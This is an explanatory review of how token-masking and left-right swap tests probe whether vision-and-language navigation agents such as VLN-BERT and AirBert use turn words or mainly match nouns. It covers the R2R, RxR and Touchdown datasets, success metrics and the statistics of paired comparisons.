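# Do Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents Follow Directions or Only Match Nouns? Token-Masking Tests and Training Remedies

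## The navigation task, its datasets and two kinds of agent

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), a program called an agent follows a written route description through an environment it sees in images. In most of this work, the agent moves a virtual camera through photographs of real buildings or streets while a simulator tracks its position. Anderson, Wu and colleagues gave the task its present form in *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), when they released such a simulator with more than 21,000 instructions written by people.

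Route directions name things ("the piano") as well as movements ("turn left"), and a person following them normally needs both. Agents improved a good deal after 2017, but Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023) reported in *Which way is 'right'?* that some leading agents relied on the nouns alone. Judging such a finding requires knowing what an agent receives, what it can do at each step and what counts as success.

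### One episode from start to stop

Hahn and colleagues illustrate the task with the instruction "walk down the hallway and turn left at the piano". The simulator places the agent at a starting point with a set heading and gives it the whole instruction at once. The building is represented as a graph in which each node is a spot where a camera took a 360-degree panorama, and an edge joins two nodes if a robot could travel between them. At every step the agent receives images from its current node and a list of neighbouring nodes, and it either moves to a neighbour or stops. For the piano instruction, it would move along the hallway for two or three panoramas until the piano comes into view, move to the neighbour on the left, and then stop. Stopping ends the episode, and the simulator measures the distance from the final node to the goal.

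*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) likens moving between nodes to teleportation, because one panorama replaces another some metres away with nothing in between. The paper also notes that the first agent, from 2017, had separate actions for turning its camera by 30 degrees, whereas nearly all later agents receive the full panorama and pick a neighbouring node directly. For these later agents, "turn left" has no action of its own. It has to influence which neighbour they pick, and which neighbour is on the left depends on the direction the agent came from.

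### The buildings, the streets and the instructions

The panoramas come from Matterport3D, which has 10,800 panoramas from 90 buildings, including houses, hotels, offices and churches. They were taken 2.25 metres apart on average. A typical building has 117 panoramas, each with about four neighbours.

Anderson and colleagues built the Room-to-Room dataset (R2R) on these graphs. They sampled a start and a goal, mostly in different rooms, computed the shortest path between them, and kept only paths of at least 5 metres and four to six hops. For each path, they collected three descriptions from crowd workers, who saw it marked in a 3D viewer. The workers were asked to write directions that would get "a smart robot" to the goal, but the directions did not have to follow the marked path exactly. A typical sentence is "Go past the bathroom and stop next to the bed."

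*Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) introduced RxR, a dataset that uses the same buildings but has longer and less regular routes. Of these routes, 44.5% are not the shortest way to the goal. Annotators spoke their instructions in English, Hindi or Telugu while moving along the route, then transcribed the recordings. The instructions are much longer than R2R's, averaging 101 words in English.

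*Touchdown* (Chen, Suhr and colleagues, 2018) moves the task outdoors, linking 29,641 Google Street View panoramas of New York into one graph. The instruction writers could not mention any text visible in the images, such as street or shop names, so their directions depend on traffic lights, buildings and turns. The full task ends with a search for a hidden teddy bear, but navigation studies can use the route part separately. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) count an average of 34 panoramas per Touchdown route, compared with six in R2R.

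Krantz and colleagues objected that a graph gives the agent too much help. The agent cannot bump into anything, always knows its position, and learns from the graph where it can walk. They transferred R2R into 3D reconstructions of the same buildings, a version now called R2R-CE, for "continuous environments". The agent moves forward 0.25 metres, turns left or right by 15 degrees, or stops, so turning is an action, unlike in the graph version. It has one forward-facing camera and no position signal. An average route takes about 56 actions instead of four to six hops. Only 77% of the R2R routes could be transferred, because the others ran into holes in the reconstruction or furniture that had moved between photographs.

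RxR also has a continuous version. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), its agent takes the same forward step, turns by 30 degrees, and cannot slide along a wall after a collision. R2R-CE allows sliding, and its simulated robot is slimmer, with a radius of 0.10 metres compared with 0.18 for RxR's, according to *ETPNav* (2023). Both versions remain in use, and the navigation system *MATCH* (2026) reports its results on these two.

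| Dataset | Routes | Instructions | Average words | Average route | Movement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | 7,189 | 21,567 | 29 | 10 m | hops | Anderson and colleagues |
| RxR | 16,522 | 126,069 | 78 | 14.9 m | hops | Ku and colleagues |
| Touchdown | 9,326 | 9,326 | 90 (route part) | 34 panoramas | hops | Chen and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues |
| R2R-CE | 5,611 | from R2R | 32 | 9.89 m | 0.25 m, 15° | *ETPNav*; Krantz and colleagues |
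| RxR-CE | from RxR | from RxR | 120 | 15.23 m | 0.25 m, 30° | *ETPNav*; *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* |

The two word counts for RxR differ. *ETP-R1* (2025) repeats the figure of 120 words for the continuous version, while Ku and colleagues count 78 across their three languages, so comparisons of instruction length need some care.

### What counts as success

The main measure is the success rate, the percentage of episodes in which the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal. In R2R that margin is roughly one panorama. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still gives 3 metres as the usual threshold. A more lenient variant, oracle success, counts an episode if the agent came within 3 metres of the goal at any moment. A large gap between the two rates suggests that the agent has trouble stopping at the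 goal. Touchdown's counterpart to the success rate, task completion, requires the agent to stop at the goal panorama or one next to it.

Success rate ignores the length of the walk. A working group on evaluation, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, therefore recommended success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{successes}} \min\left(1, \frac{d_i}{w_i}\right)$$

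Here $N$ is the number of all episodes, but the sum includes only the successful ones, so failures add nothing. For episode $i$, $d_i$ is the shortest distance from start to goal and $w_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. An agent scores 0.5 if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary, or if it succeeds half the time and takes the shortest path whenever it does.

Neither measure shows whether the agent took the described route. Anderson, Wu and colleagues deliberately left the route out of the R2R score because many of the instructions do not specify one. This would be a serious omission for RxR, whose routes include detours, and papers such as *ETP-R1* prioritize normalized dynamic time warping (nDTW) on that dataset, which measures how closely the agent's path follows the reference path.

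Results also depend on which buildings the agent is tested in. R2R uses 61 buildings for training and sets aside 1,020 instructions in those same buildings as the "seen" validation split. The unseen validation split has 2,349 instructions in 11 other buildings, and the test split has 4,173 in 18 more. The first agent reached 38.6% success on the seen split and 21.8% on the unseen one. Anderson, Wu and colleagues suspected that what it had learned about visual appearance was specific to the training buildings. People reached 86.4% on the test split. Later papers mostly report unseen results.

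### Ranking whole routes or choosing single steps

A path-ranking agent scores complete candidate routes against the instruction and picks the best match. Another agent generates the candidates, usually up to 30 according to Hahn and colleagues, with a beam search, which extends several promising partial routes at once. The ranking model can therefore use the panoramas along each whole route, including those at its endpoint. Majumdar, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web*, accordingly assume that the robot has already explored the building and stored it in memory, as a household robot might. Hahn and colleagues describe their own study as one without prior exploration, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. In their comparison, the path-ranking agents have an SPL of 0.01, which makes sense only if the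 distance travelled includes the search for candidates.

A step-by-step agent, which papers call sequential, chooses one or a few moves at a time based on what it has seen so far. It has to keep track of how much of the instruction it has carried out, and an early wrong move changes every image it sees afterward. When it reaches the piano, it may not yet have seen what lies beyond either turn.

Four systems from 2020 and 2021 appear repeatedly in the tests of word use. VLN-BERT, by Majumdar and colleagues, is a path-ranking agent built on BERT, a text model trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. Majumdar and colleagues trained it further on 3.3 million captioned web images and then on R2R routes, where it had to pick the one successful route out of four. They input each image region with its angle to the agent's direction of travel, because an object on the left is on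 the right when one walks the other way. This gives the model the geometry it would need to interpret "left". AirBert, from *Airbert* (2021), extends VLN-BERT with another training objective and data from Airbnb.

Recurrent VLN-BERT has a similar name to VLN-BERT but shares little with it beyond being derived from BERT. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *VLN BERT*, wrote the name with a small circular arrow in the middle, which is easily lost in print. The agent works step by step, using a state vector that summarises the instruction and the journey so far. At each node, it compares that state with the views in the available directions, moves towards the best match, and writes the chosen direction back into the state.

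PREVALENT, introduced in *Towards Learning a Generic Agent for Vision-and-Language Navigation via Pre-training* (2020), is also a step-by-step agent. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Embodied Vision Navigation* (2021), it first trains on triplets of image, text and action by filling in hidden words and predicting the next action. Hong and colleagues started one version of their agent from PREVALENT's trained weights, so results for the two are not fully independent.

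On the R2R test split, Hahn and colleagues list success rates of 54% for PREVALENT, 63% for Recurrent VLN-BERT, 73% for VLN-BERT and 78% for AirBert. The 73% somewhat overstates VLN-BERT's performance, since Majumdar and colleagues obtained it with an ensemble. Even so, the path-ranking agents appeared to be approaching the human success rate.

All four systems are now historical. Current agents mostly build on large language models and vision-language models, as *EvolveNav* (2025) does. *A Survey on Improving Human Robot Collaboration through Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Yakolli, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) traces this shift from BERT onwards. A result about VLN-BERT does not automatically hold for these newer agents.

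### Grounding and shortcuts

Grounding means linking a word or phrase to the object, place or movement it refers to. To ground the piano instruction, an agent has to link "piano" to a region of an image and "turn left" to a movement. Majumdar and colleagues offer some evidence that VLN-BERT grounds objects. When they deleted "stop next to the fridge" from an instruction, the image regions showing the fridge became less important to the model's score. This result doesn't show what the model does with a phrase like "turn left".

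A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer on the training and test data but is not what the task is meant to require, so relying on it fails when the data change. Route length is one such shortcut in R2R. Anderson, Wu and colleagues programmed a baseline that faces a random direction and then makes five forward moves, and it reaches the goal in 13.2% of test episodes without using the instructions. Ku and colleagues warned that such regularities might let agents score well while mostly ignoring the language, so they varied the routes in RxR. Testing on an unseen split does not remove these shortcuts, because the rules for sampling routes and the habits of the people describing them stay the same even though the buildings are new.

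Nouns could serve as a similar shortcut. Hahn and colleagues found that nouns make up 28% of the words in R2R instructions and "left" and "right" together make up 7%, or about eight nouns and two turns in an average instruction. Anderson, Wu and colleagues noticed that their instruction writers occasionally confused left and right, and that a reader could recover if the text mentioned enough visible things. If a building has only one piano and the goal is just beside it, an agent that only looks for a hallway and a piano will stop within 3 metres of the goal. Its success rate will be the same as that of an agent that turned left because the instruction said so, so success rate alone doesn't show which words an agent used.

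## How a token-masking test works and what it can show

A token-masking test hides one kind of word in every instruction to find out whether an agent uses those words. Hahn and colleagues ran this test on agents trained in the usual way, keeping the buildings, starting points and goals the same. An agent that relied on the hidden words should reach the goal less often.

### The procedure on one instruction

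1. Run the trained agent on the unseen validation split with the original instructions and note its success rate.
2. Tag each word's part of speech with software. Hahn and colleagues used a library called NLTK, and Zhu and colleagues used one called Stanza.
3. Choose a token set, the group of words to hide, such as all nouns.
4. Replace every member of the set with a mask symbol. The symbol takes the word's place, so the other words keep their positions.
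5. Run the same agent on the same episodes with the masked instructions, and compare the two success rates.

A longer version of the piano instruction is "Walk down the hallway, turn left at the piano and stop by the second door." The table shows what the agent receives in each variant of the test, with □ as the mask symbol.

| Variant | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Nouns masked | Walk down the □, turn left at the □ and stop by the second □. |
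| Random control for nouns | Walk □ the hallway, turn left □ the piano and □ by the second door. |
| Objects replaced | Walk down the sofa, turn left at the portrait and stop by the second boat. |
| "Left" and "right" masked | Walk down the hallway, turn □ at the piano and stop by the second door. |
| Random control for "left" and "right" | Walk down the hallway, turn left at □ piano and stop by the second door. |
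| Swap | Walk down the hallway, turn right at the piano and stop by the second door. |

Masking an object word removes information, whereas replacing it with another adds false information. An agent that has learned to look for the objects named in its instructions should therefore do worse with a wrong noun than with a masked one. The effect also depends on what the building contains, because a false "sofa" can lead the agent to a real sofa, while a false "boat" is unlikely to match anything there. Zhu and colleagues drew their replacements at random from other object words, which mixes the two cases. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robot arms, avoids this by drawing replacements from a list of 50 objects that appear in none of its scenes.

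### Which words belong to a token set

There is no standard list of spatial words. Hahn and colleagues compiled one from benchmark instructions, and Zhu and colleagues chose a shorter one. The table shows each list and the share of R2R words it covers. Multiplying that share by the average instruction length (29.37 words by Hahn and colleagues' count) gives the average number of words the test hides per instruction.

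| Token set | Members | Share of words | Words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns (Hahn) | all words tagged as nouns | 28% | 8.2 |
| Verbs (Hahn) | all words tagged as verbs | 12% | 3.5 |
| Adjectives (Hahn) | all words tagged as adjectives | 5% | 1.5 |
| Objects (Hahn) | a preset list | 10% | 2.9 |
| Numerical (Hahn) | number words | 1% | 0.3 |
| Spatial (Hahn) | right, left, straight, toward, around, near, front, above, through, down, up, between, past | 13% | 3.8 |
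| Left-right (Hahn) | left, right | 7% | 2.1 |
| Objects (Zhu) | nouns and proper nouns | 19.8% | 5.8 |
| Directions (Zhu) | left, right, back, front, forward, stop | 7.3% | 2.1 |

The two lists of spatial words share only "left", "right" and "front". In the sample instruction, Hahn and colleagues' list would hide "down" and "left", while Zhu and colleagues' list would hide "left" and "stop". Without "stop", an agent may take every turn correctly and still end the episode in the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues suspect something like this in an outdoor agent that has a separate mechanism for stopping. Hahn and colleagues' list also includes words like "past" and "between", which place the agent relative to a landmark. The choice of words to hide can change the result substantially. For Recurrent VLN-BERT, hiding all 13 spatial words lowers success by 13 points, while hiding only "left" and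 "right" lowers it by 8.

Not every noun names an object, either. Zhu and colleagues' tagger labels "middle" as an object word in "the middle of the next room", although it describes a position. Hahn and colleagues' preset objects make up barely a third of their nouns, and the rest probably include words such as "end" and "side". Noun masking therefore removes more than landmarks, so a drop in performance can't be attributed to the loss of landmarks alone.

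The published word counts are also inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues counted six direction words, including "left" and "right", but found that all six make up hardly more of the text than Hahn and colleagues reported for "left" and "right" alone. Part of the difference may arise because Hahn and colleagues counted words in the whole dataset, while Zhu and colleagues counted them in the episodes they tested.

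Numbers are so rare in R2R that masking them leaves most instructions unchanged, and an average over all episodes would hide almost any effect. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran their number test only on instructions that contain a number, about 2,000 from RxR and 1,000 from Touchdown.

A masking test can also have the opposite purpose. *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark for the reliability of navigation agents, hides only words it classifies as non-essential, such as function words and adjectives with little spatial relevance. A small drop in performance on this test indicates robustness, whereas a small drop after hiding "left" and "right" suggests that the agent ignores part of the instruction.

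### The random-masking control

Noun masking hides about four times as many words as left-right masking, so it might lower performance more simply because less text remains. As a control, Zhu and colleagues hide the same number of randomly chosen words in each instruction and average five runs, since each run hides different words. Only the part of the drop that exceeds the control's is evidence that the kind of word matters.

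Correcting for the effect of hiding random words can greatly reduce the drop attributed to object words. For EnvDrop, an older step-by-step agent, hiding object words cut success on R2R by 36%, but hiding the same number of random words cut it by 31%.

The control is imperfect because its random words can include words from the set being tested. In Zhu and colleagues' published example, the control for direction words hides "stop", which is on their direction list. Object words make up about a fifth of the text, so a control that hides six words will hide roughly one object word on average. The comparison therefore somewhat understates how much the effect of hiding the tested words differs from the effect of hiding other words.

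Hahn and colleagues did not run a random control. Their other token sets are a rough substitute, but the largest, spatial words, covers fewer than half as many words as the noun set.

### The swap test

The swap test exchanges "left" and "right", so the instruction stays fluent and equally long but describes different turns. An agent that ignores these words will behave as before, but one that follows them will turn the wrong way and usually miss the goal, so a fall in success is the desirable result. The fall should also be larger than under left-right masking, where the agent can still guess the correct turn.

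After an instruction is swapped, the simulator still measures success at the old goal, even though the new instruction no longer leads there. An agent that follows the new instruction perfectly therefore scores the same as one that is lost. For this reason, *What Should a Navigator Remember?* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats success at the old goal as secondary and instead scores the direction of the agent's first turn. *NavBind* (2026) raises a related objection to an earlier dataset of instructions with deliberate errors, because its altered instructions have no matching reference routes.

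Success can also change much less than behaviour. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) tested a baseline version of its navigation system on 389 instructions after swapping the words in the first clause of each. The swap reversed 44% of the system's first turns, but success fell by only 8.5 points.

The words "left" and "right" do not always describe a turn. Swapping them mechanically turns "stop right before the door" into nonsense. Karim and colleagues, who also swap the words when they mirror images for training, leave such uses alone. They check their rule by applying it twice, which should restore the original text. It did so for all but one of 50,496 instructions, and the exception contained the typo "leFt". The 50,496 instructions made up 87.8% of their training set. The rest had no directional "left" or "right", so a swap could not affect them, and including them in an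 average would make the swap's effect look smaller.

Even a directional "left" can belong to a landmark ("the door on the left") or to a movement ("turn left"). Hahn and colleagues' swap rule covers both. Peng and colleagues accept only movements, and their other conditions are strict too:

- The first part of the instruction contains exactly one "left" or "right".
- The reference route turns that way by 45 to 135 degrees within the first 5 metres.
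- A point 2 metres away in the mirrored direction is walkable.

Only 94 of 1,839 episodes met all the conditions, and Peng and colleagues kept 82 of them to get equal numbers of left and right turns.

### Three ways to state a drop

Let $S_0$ be the success rate with the original instructions, $S_T$ the success rate with token set $T$ hidden, and $n_T$ the average number of words hidden.

$$\text{absolute drop} = S_0 - S_T$$

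$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{S_0 - S_T}{S_0}$$

$$\text{drop per hidden word} = \frac{S_0 - S_T}{n_T}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of episodes, in 48% with nouns hidden, and in 54% with "left" and "right" hidden. Hiding nouns lowers success by 12 points (a 20% relative drop), and hiding the two direction words lowers it by 6 points (10%), so nouns appear twice as important on both measures. Per hidden word, however, the drop is 1.5 points for nouns and 2.9 for the direction words, which makes the direction words appear more important.

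Hahn and colleagues publish success rates, from which readers can calculate absolute drops. Zhu and colleagues publish relative drops, which make sense because they compare indoor agents that succeed about half the time with outdoor agents that rarely exceed 16%. But a relative drop exaggerates noise when the starting rate is low. The drop per word corrects for the number of words hidden, but it assumes that hiding each word lowers success by the same amount. Hiding the eighth noun may matter much less than hiding the first, or much more if the agent could still find its way with the seven nouns left after the first was hidden. A control that hides the same number of random words avoids that assumption.

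### How large a drop has to be

A finite set of episodes gives an imprecise success rate. If the 2,349 instructions of the unseen split were independent trials, an agent with 56% success would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{2349}} \approx 0.010,$$

or about one percentage point, and a 95% interval of two points either side. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same formula to a model that solves half of 164 programming problems, where the standard error is 4 points. The 82 episodes of Peng and colleagues would give about 5.5 points at 50%, which is the price of their strict selection.

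A masking test compares two rates. Treating them as separate samples raises the standard error of the difference to about 1.4 points, but this ignores that the agent faced the same episodes twice. Most easy routes stay easy and most hopeless ones stay hopeless, so their contribution cancels. Let $b$ be the share of episodes that the agent completes only with the original instruction, and $c$ the share that it completes only with the masked one. The drop is $b - c$, and its paired standard error is

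$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

If $b$ is 3% and $c$ is 2%, the drop is one point and its standard error is just under half a point. This drop is borderline significant under the paired calculation but would look like noise under the unpaired one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever feasible.

Publishing $b$ and $c$ would also help readers interpret the results. If an agent loses 15% of episodes and gains another 15%, its success rate doesn't change, even though hiding the words clearly affected the agent. Neither Hahn and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report these shares.

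All these figures are still too optimistic because the episodes are not independent. The 2,349 instructions describe only 783 routes in 11 buildings. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, a design effect of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of items in a cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With three instructions per route and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 40%. Clustering by building can matter even more. Karim and colleagues resampled whole buildings and obtained a 95% interval from 47.1% to 58.8% for a success rate of 53.3%. Treating their 1,839 episodes as independent would give roughly 51% to 56%. Pairing removes some of this variation, but the effect of masking can still differ between buildings, depending on how distinctive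 their landmarks are.

### What a masked instruction cannot settle

Masked text can itself confuse the agent, and a larger sample does not fix this. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) examined how the text models BERT and RoBERTa represent sentences as more words are masked. In short texts, masking two important words produced representations far outside anything in the training data. An agent may therefore fail because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of what the missing words meant.

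This is a particular problem for the comparison between nouns and directions. One stage of VLN-BERT's training uses the mask symbol to hide 15% of the words at random. Left-right masking hides only 7%, but noun masking hides 28%, so part of the drop for nouns could come from the unusual number of masks. The random control helps here as well, because it masks the same number of words. The way words are removed may matter too. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared five ways of removing the same words, including a mask symbol and deletion, on the reasoning that any difference in accuracy must then come from the method. The swap test largely avoids this problem, since its instructions contain only ordinary words.

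Other words may also carry the information that a test hides. In "turn left into the kitchen", an agent that can see the kitchen doesn't need "left", and one that follows "left" may not need "kitchen". Hiding either word alone might then not affect performance, even if the agent normally uses both. Noun masking also overstates an agent's reliance on nouns. "Turn left at the □" gives a direction but not the place to turn, so some of the drop in performance comes from the agent being unable to use the direction.

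An unchanged success rate is also ambiguous if the agent had nowhere else to go. An agent doesn't need the word "left" in a corridor that only bends left. Hahn and colleagues checked for this in the unseen split, counting a turn wherever the heading changes by more than 30 degrees between neighbouring nodes. Routes have 1.67 such turns on average, and 92.87% of the turns offered at least one other path, so a lack of choice is unlikely to explain an unchanged success rate across the whole split. However, the other paths include going straight on, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent could have turned the opposite way. An agent that takes a different path may also still succeed if that path rejoins the route or ends within 3 metres of the goal.

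### Hiding words during training as well

The tests described so far hide words only after training. In *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas*, Schumann and Riezler (2022) hid them during both training and testing. On Touchdown, their agent still performed well without direction words, whereas one outdoor agent tested by Zhu and colleagues had lost 90% of its success. Schumann and Riezler believe their agent learned to infer the turns from repetitions in the instruction and the words around each gap.

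Both results can be right. Masking words at test time measures how much a trained agent depends on them. Masking them during training as well measures how well an agent can learn the task without them, and so how much of their information is available elsewhere. An agent can depend heavily on "left" even if the rest of the text would have been enough, or ignore "left" even when nothing else indicates the turn. Test-time masking is the relevant test of whether existing agents only match nouns, even though the masked instructions are unlike those the agents were trained on.

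Retraining an agent on masked input makes that input familiar, but the test then examines the retrained agent instead of the original. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls such a retrained model a proxy. In its experiments with image classifiers, retraining on pictures with half the patches removed changed a convolutional network's behaviour considerably but a transformer's very little, so the need for retraining may depend on the architecture.

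*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes a compromise for text models, which is to hide a random share of the words in each example during fine-tuning, from none to all. A single model then learns to handle both complete and masked text. If a navigation agent were trained this way, the same agent would be used and tested, although practice with so many gaps might also teach it to rely less on any one kind of word.

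## Path-ranking agents: success from nouns alone, and why

Hahn and colleagues ran the masking and swap tests on two path-ranking agents, VLN-BERT (2020) and AirBert (2021), using R2R's unseen validation split. Hiding the nouns reduced each agent's successful episodes by hundreds. Swapping "left" and "right" reduced AirBert's by ten and increased VLN-BERT's by four.

### What each kind of word was worth

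The success rates in the table come from Hahn and colleagues. The drops are calculated from those rates, and the last column for each agent shows the drop divided by the average number of words hidden.

| Instruction | Words hidden | VLN-BERT success (%) | Drop | Drop per word | AirBert success (%) | Drop | Drop per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 55.90 | | | 66.45 | | |
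| Nouns masked | 8.2 | 43.68 | 12.22 | 1.49 | 49.94 | 16.51 | 2.01 |
| Objects masked | 2.9 | 50.40 | 5.50 | 1.87 | 57.47 | 8.98 | 3.06 |
| Verbs masked | 3.5 | 55.77 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 65.94 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Adjectives masked | 1.5 | 55.77 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 65.82 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Numbers masked | 0.3 | 55.94 | −0.04 | −0.14 | 63.64 | 2.81 | 9.57 |
| Spatial words masked | 3.8 | 55.64 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 64.58 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
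| "Left" and "right" masked | 2.1 | 55.56 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 65.82 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 0 | 56.07 | −0.17 | | 66.03 | 0.42 | |

The greater number of nouns does not explain the contrast, because the drop is also larger per hidden word. VLN-BERT's performance falls about nine times as much for each hidden noun as for each hidden "left" or "right", and AirBert's falls between six and seven times as much.

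Comparing word categories of similar size leads to the same conclusion without assuming that every masked word reduces performance equally. Masking only the objects, verbs or spatial words removes roughly three or four words per instruction. VLN-BERT loses 5.50 points when objects are masked, 0.13 when verbs are masked and 0.26 when spatial words are masked.

Most of the minor drops are too small to interpret. VLN-BERT loses 0.34 points when "left" and "right" are hidden, a difference of eight episodes that is well within the unpaired standard error of about 1.4 points. The losses from hiding nouns and objects are several times that error.

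Hahn and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that success falls by less than 2% for every kind of word except nouns. Hiding object words lowers success by 5.5 points for VLN-BERT and 9 for AirBert, and hiding numbers lowers AirBert's by 2.8. Their 2023 AAMAS extended abstract also lists objects as an exception, so only AirBert's drop from hiding numbers still conflicts with the claim.

That loss is odd because the average instruction has only about 0.3 number words, so at least seven in ten instructions should have none. The whole loss must then come from the rest, where success would have fallen by roughly ten points or more. VLN-BERT has no similar loss, and Hahn and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

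AirBert's advantage over VLN-BERT also depends partly on nouns. The gap is 10.6 points with the original instructions, 10.0 with "left" and "right" swapped, and 6.3 with nouns hidden. AirBert's extra training therefore seems to have considerably improved its use of nouns but hardly changed its use of turn words.

Both agents scored below their published results. Hahn and colleagues retrained VLN-BERT and scored 3.36 points lower than Majumdar and colleagues had reported, a gap Hahn's team attributes to different hardware and driver versions. This matters little for comparing kinds of words, since every row of the table uses the same trained agent.

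### What remains without nouns, text or images

In Hahn and colleagues' tests, VLN-BERT succeeded in 43.68% of episodes with only the nouns hidden, compared with 30.23% with the whole instruction hidden. Their conclusion that the rankers rely "only on the noun tokens" therefore does not seem to be literally true of VLN-BERT, since the two rates would then be about the same.

The full instruction thus adds 25.7 points to VLN-BERT's score, and hiding the nouns removes 12.2 of them, a little under half. The other words must supply most of the rest, even though hiding any one kind of them doesn't lower the score while the nouns are present. They are probably redundant when the ranker can match the nouns, but still help when the nouns are missing. Swapping "left" and "right" in instructions with masked nouns would show whether turn words provide some of this help, but Hahn and colleagues did not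 try this combination. Their results therefore show that nouns are almost sufficient for VLN-BERT's usual success, but not that it can use only nouns.

VLN-BERT also succeeded in 26.52% of episodes when all visual input was masked. Hahn and colleagues take the two single-input scores as a sign of significant bias in the datasets. In principle, an agent should need both the instruction and the images to find a goal. For comparison, the baseline that walks five steps in a random direction succeeds in 16.3% of episodes in the unseen validation split.

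Earlier studies had found similar results for step-by-step agents. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, trained versions of the original R2R agent with the text, the images or both replaced by zeros. In unseen buildings, a version with text but no images reached 22.1%, compared with 19.6% for the complete agent. Even a version with neither reached 17.1%. It received only its previous action and which actions were available, for instance whether a wall blocked the way. Thomason and colleagues attribute this to regularities in the training routes, from which an agent can learn rules such as moving forward an average number of steps, or not turning left straight after turning right.

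The text-only agent's advantage depended on the training method. It appeared under teacher forcing, where the agent takes the correct action at every training step regardless of what it predicted, so it only sees the reference route. Under student forcing, the agent acts on its own predictions and learns to reach the goal from wherever it ends up. With this method, the complete agent scored 21.8%, the text-only version 13.9% and the image-only version 13.3%.

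In *Are You Looking?*, Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with two stronger step-by-step agents, Speaker-Follower and Self-Monitoring. The table shows each agent's success rates under the training method that worked best for its image-free version.

| Agent | Seen buildings, with images (%) | Seen buildings, without images (%) | Unseen buildings, with images (%) | Unseen buildings, without images (%) |
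|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower (teacher forcing) | 40.4 | 34.1 | 29.0 | 35.2 |
| Self-Monitoring (student forcing) | 62.8 | 36.1 | 40.5 | 39.7 |

Images helped in the buildings used for training but were useless or harmful elsewhere, so the agents had mostly learned what particular houses look like. Hu and colleagues attribute the agents' success without images to the shape of the graph. If the instruction is to turn left at the couch, and the graph allows a left turn at only one point, the agent can find the turn without seeing the couch.

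The agents of 2019 could match turn words to the available moves without seeing any objects. Hahn and colleagues found nearly the opposite for the rankers, since VLN-BERT can match objects without using the turn words. R2R instructions often describe the same route twice, once by landmarks and once by turns, so an agent can do fairly well with whichever description is easier to learn.

Better visual input may have made the landmarks easier to recognize. When Hu and colleagues added an object detector's output to Speaker-Follower's ordinary image features, its success rate in unseen buildings rose from 29.0% to 39.8%. VLN-BERT takes its image regions from a detector trained on the same labelled image dataset, Visual Genome, so it starts with something close to a list of the objects in view.

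The three studies' scores are not directly comparable. Thomason and colleagues and Hu and colleagues trained their agents without one input, so they measured how much an agent can learn from the other. Hahn and colleagues removed an input only at test time, from an agent that had learned to use both. VLN-BERT also had the advantage of choosing from a list of routes that another agent had already selected.

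### Whether the routes offered a choice

A lack of alternative paths in the buildings is an unlikely explanation, since Hahn and colleagues found at least one at 92.87% of turns, or all but about 280 of the roughly 3,900 turns in the whole split. The average turn had 1.62 alternatives. But these figures describe the building's graph, and a path-ranking agent can only choose among the routes on its list. Hahn and colleagues do not report how many of the alternatives were on that list.

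### How a ranker can do without "left"

Hahn and colleagues blame the ranking procedure itself. Take the instruction "Walk down the hallway, turn left at the piano and stop by the second door", and suppose that the list contains three routes:

- Route A follows the hallway to the piano, turns left and ends by a door.
- Route B follows the hallway to the piano, turns right and ends at a window.
- Route C leaves through the kitchen.

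Route C has no piano, so it scores badly. Routes A and B both match "hallway" and "piano", but only A ends at a door. The ranker can correctly choose A without using "left" because its input includes the views beyond the turn. It would need "left" only if B also ended at a door.

A step-by-step agent often has to choose at the piano without those views. If that difference matters, such agents should depend more on turn words. The two that Hahn and colleagues tested did lose 10 and 16 points in the swap test. The comparison is suggestive, but the agents also differ in architecture and training.

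The Matterport3D buildings make object matching easier still. Hahn and colleagues point out that they look very different from one another and often contain unique objects. In one example from Majumdar and colleagues, the instruction mentions an antelope head, a phrase that never occurs in R2R's training instructions. VLN-BERT chose a route that began differently from the described one but stopped at the right place, which counts as a full success under the success rate metric. In one of their failure examples, VLN-BERT picked a route that passed to the left of a table although the instruction said right.

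Pretraining probably also encouraged the rankers to rely on nouns. VLN-BERT learned from captioned web images before it was trained on routes, and a caption of a single picture can teach what a piano looks like but not what it means to turn left there. This stage raised the success rate by 9.2 points in Majumdar and colleagues' experiments. According to *Airbert*, the usual training tasks, guessing hidden words and deciding whether text and images belong together, mainly teach links between words and objects.

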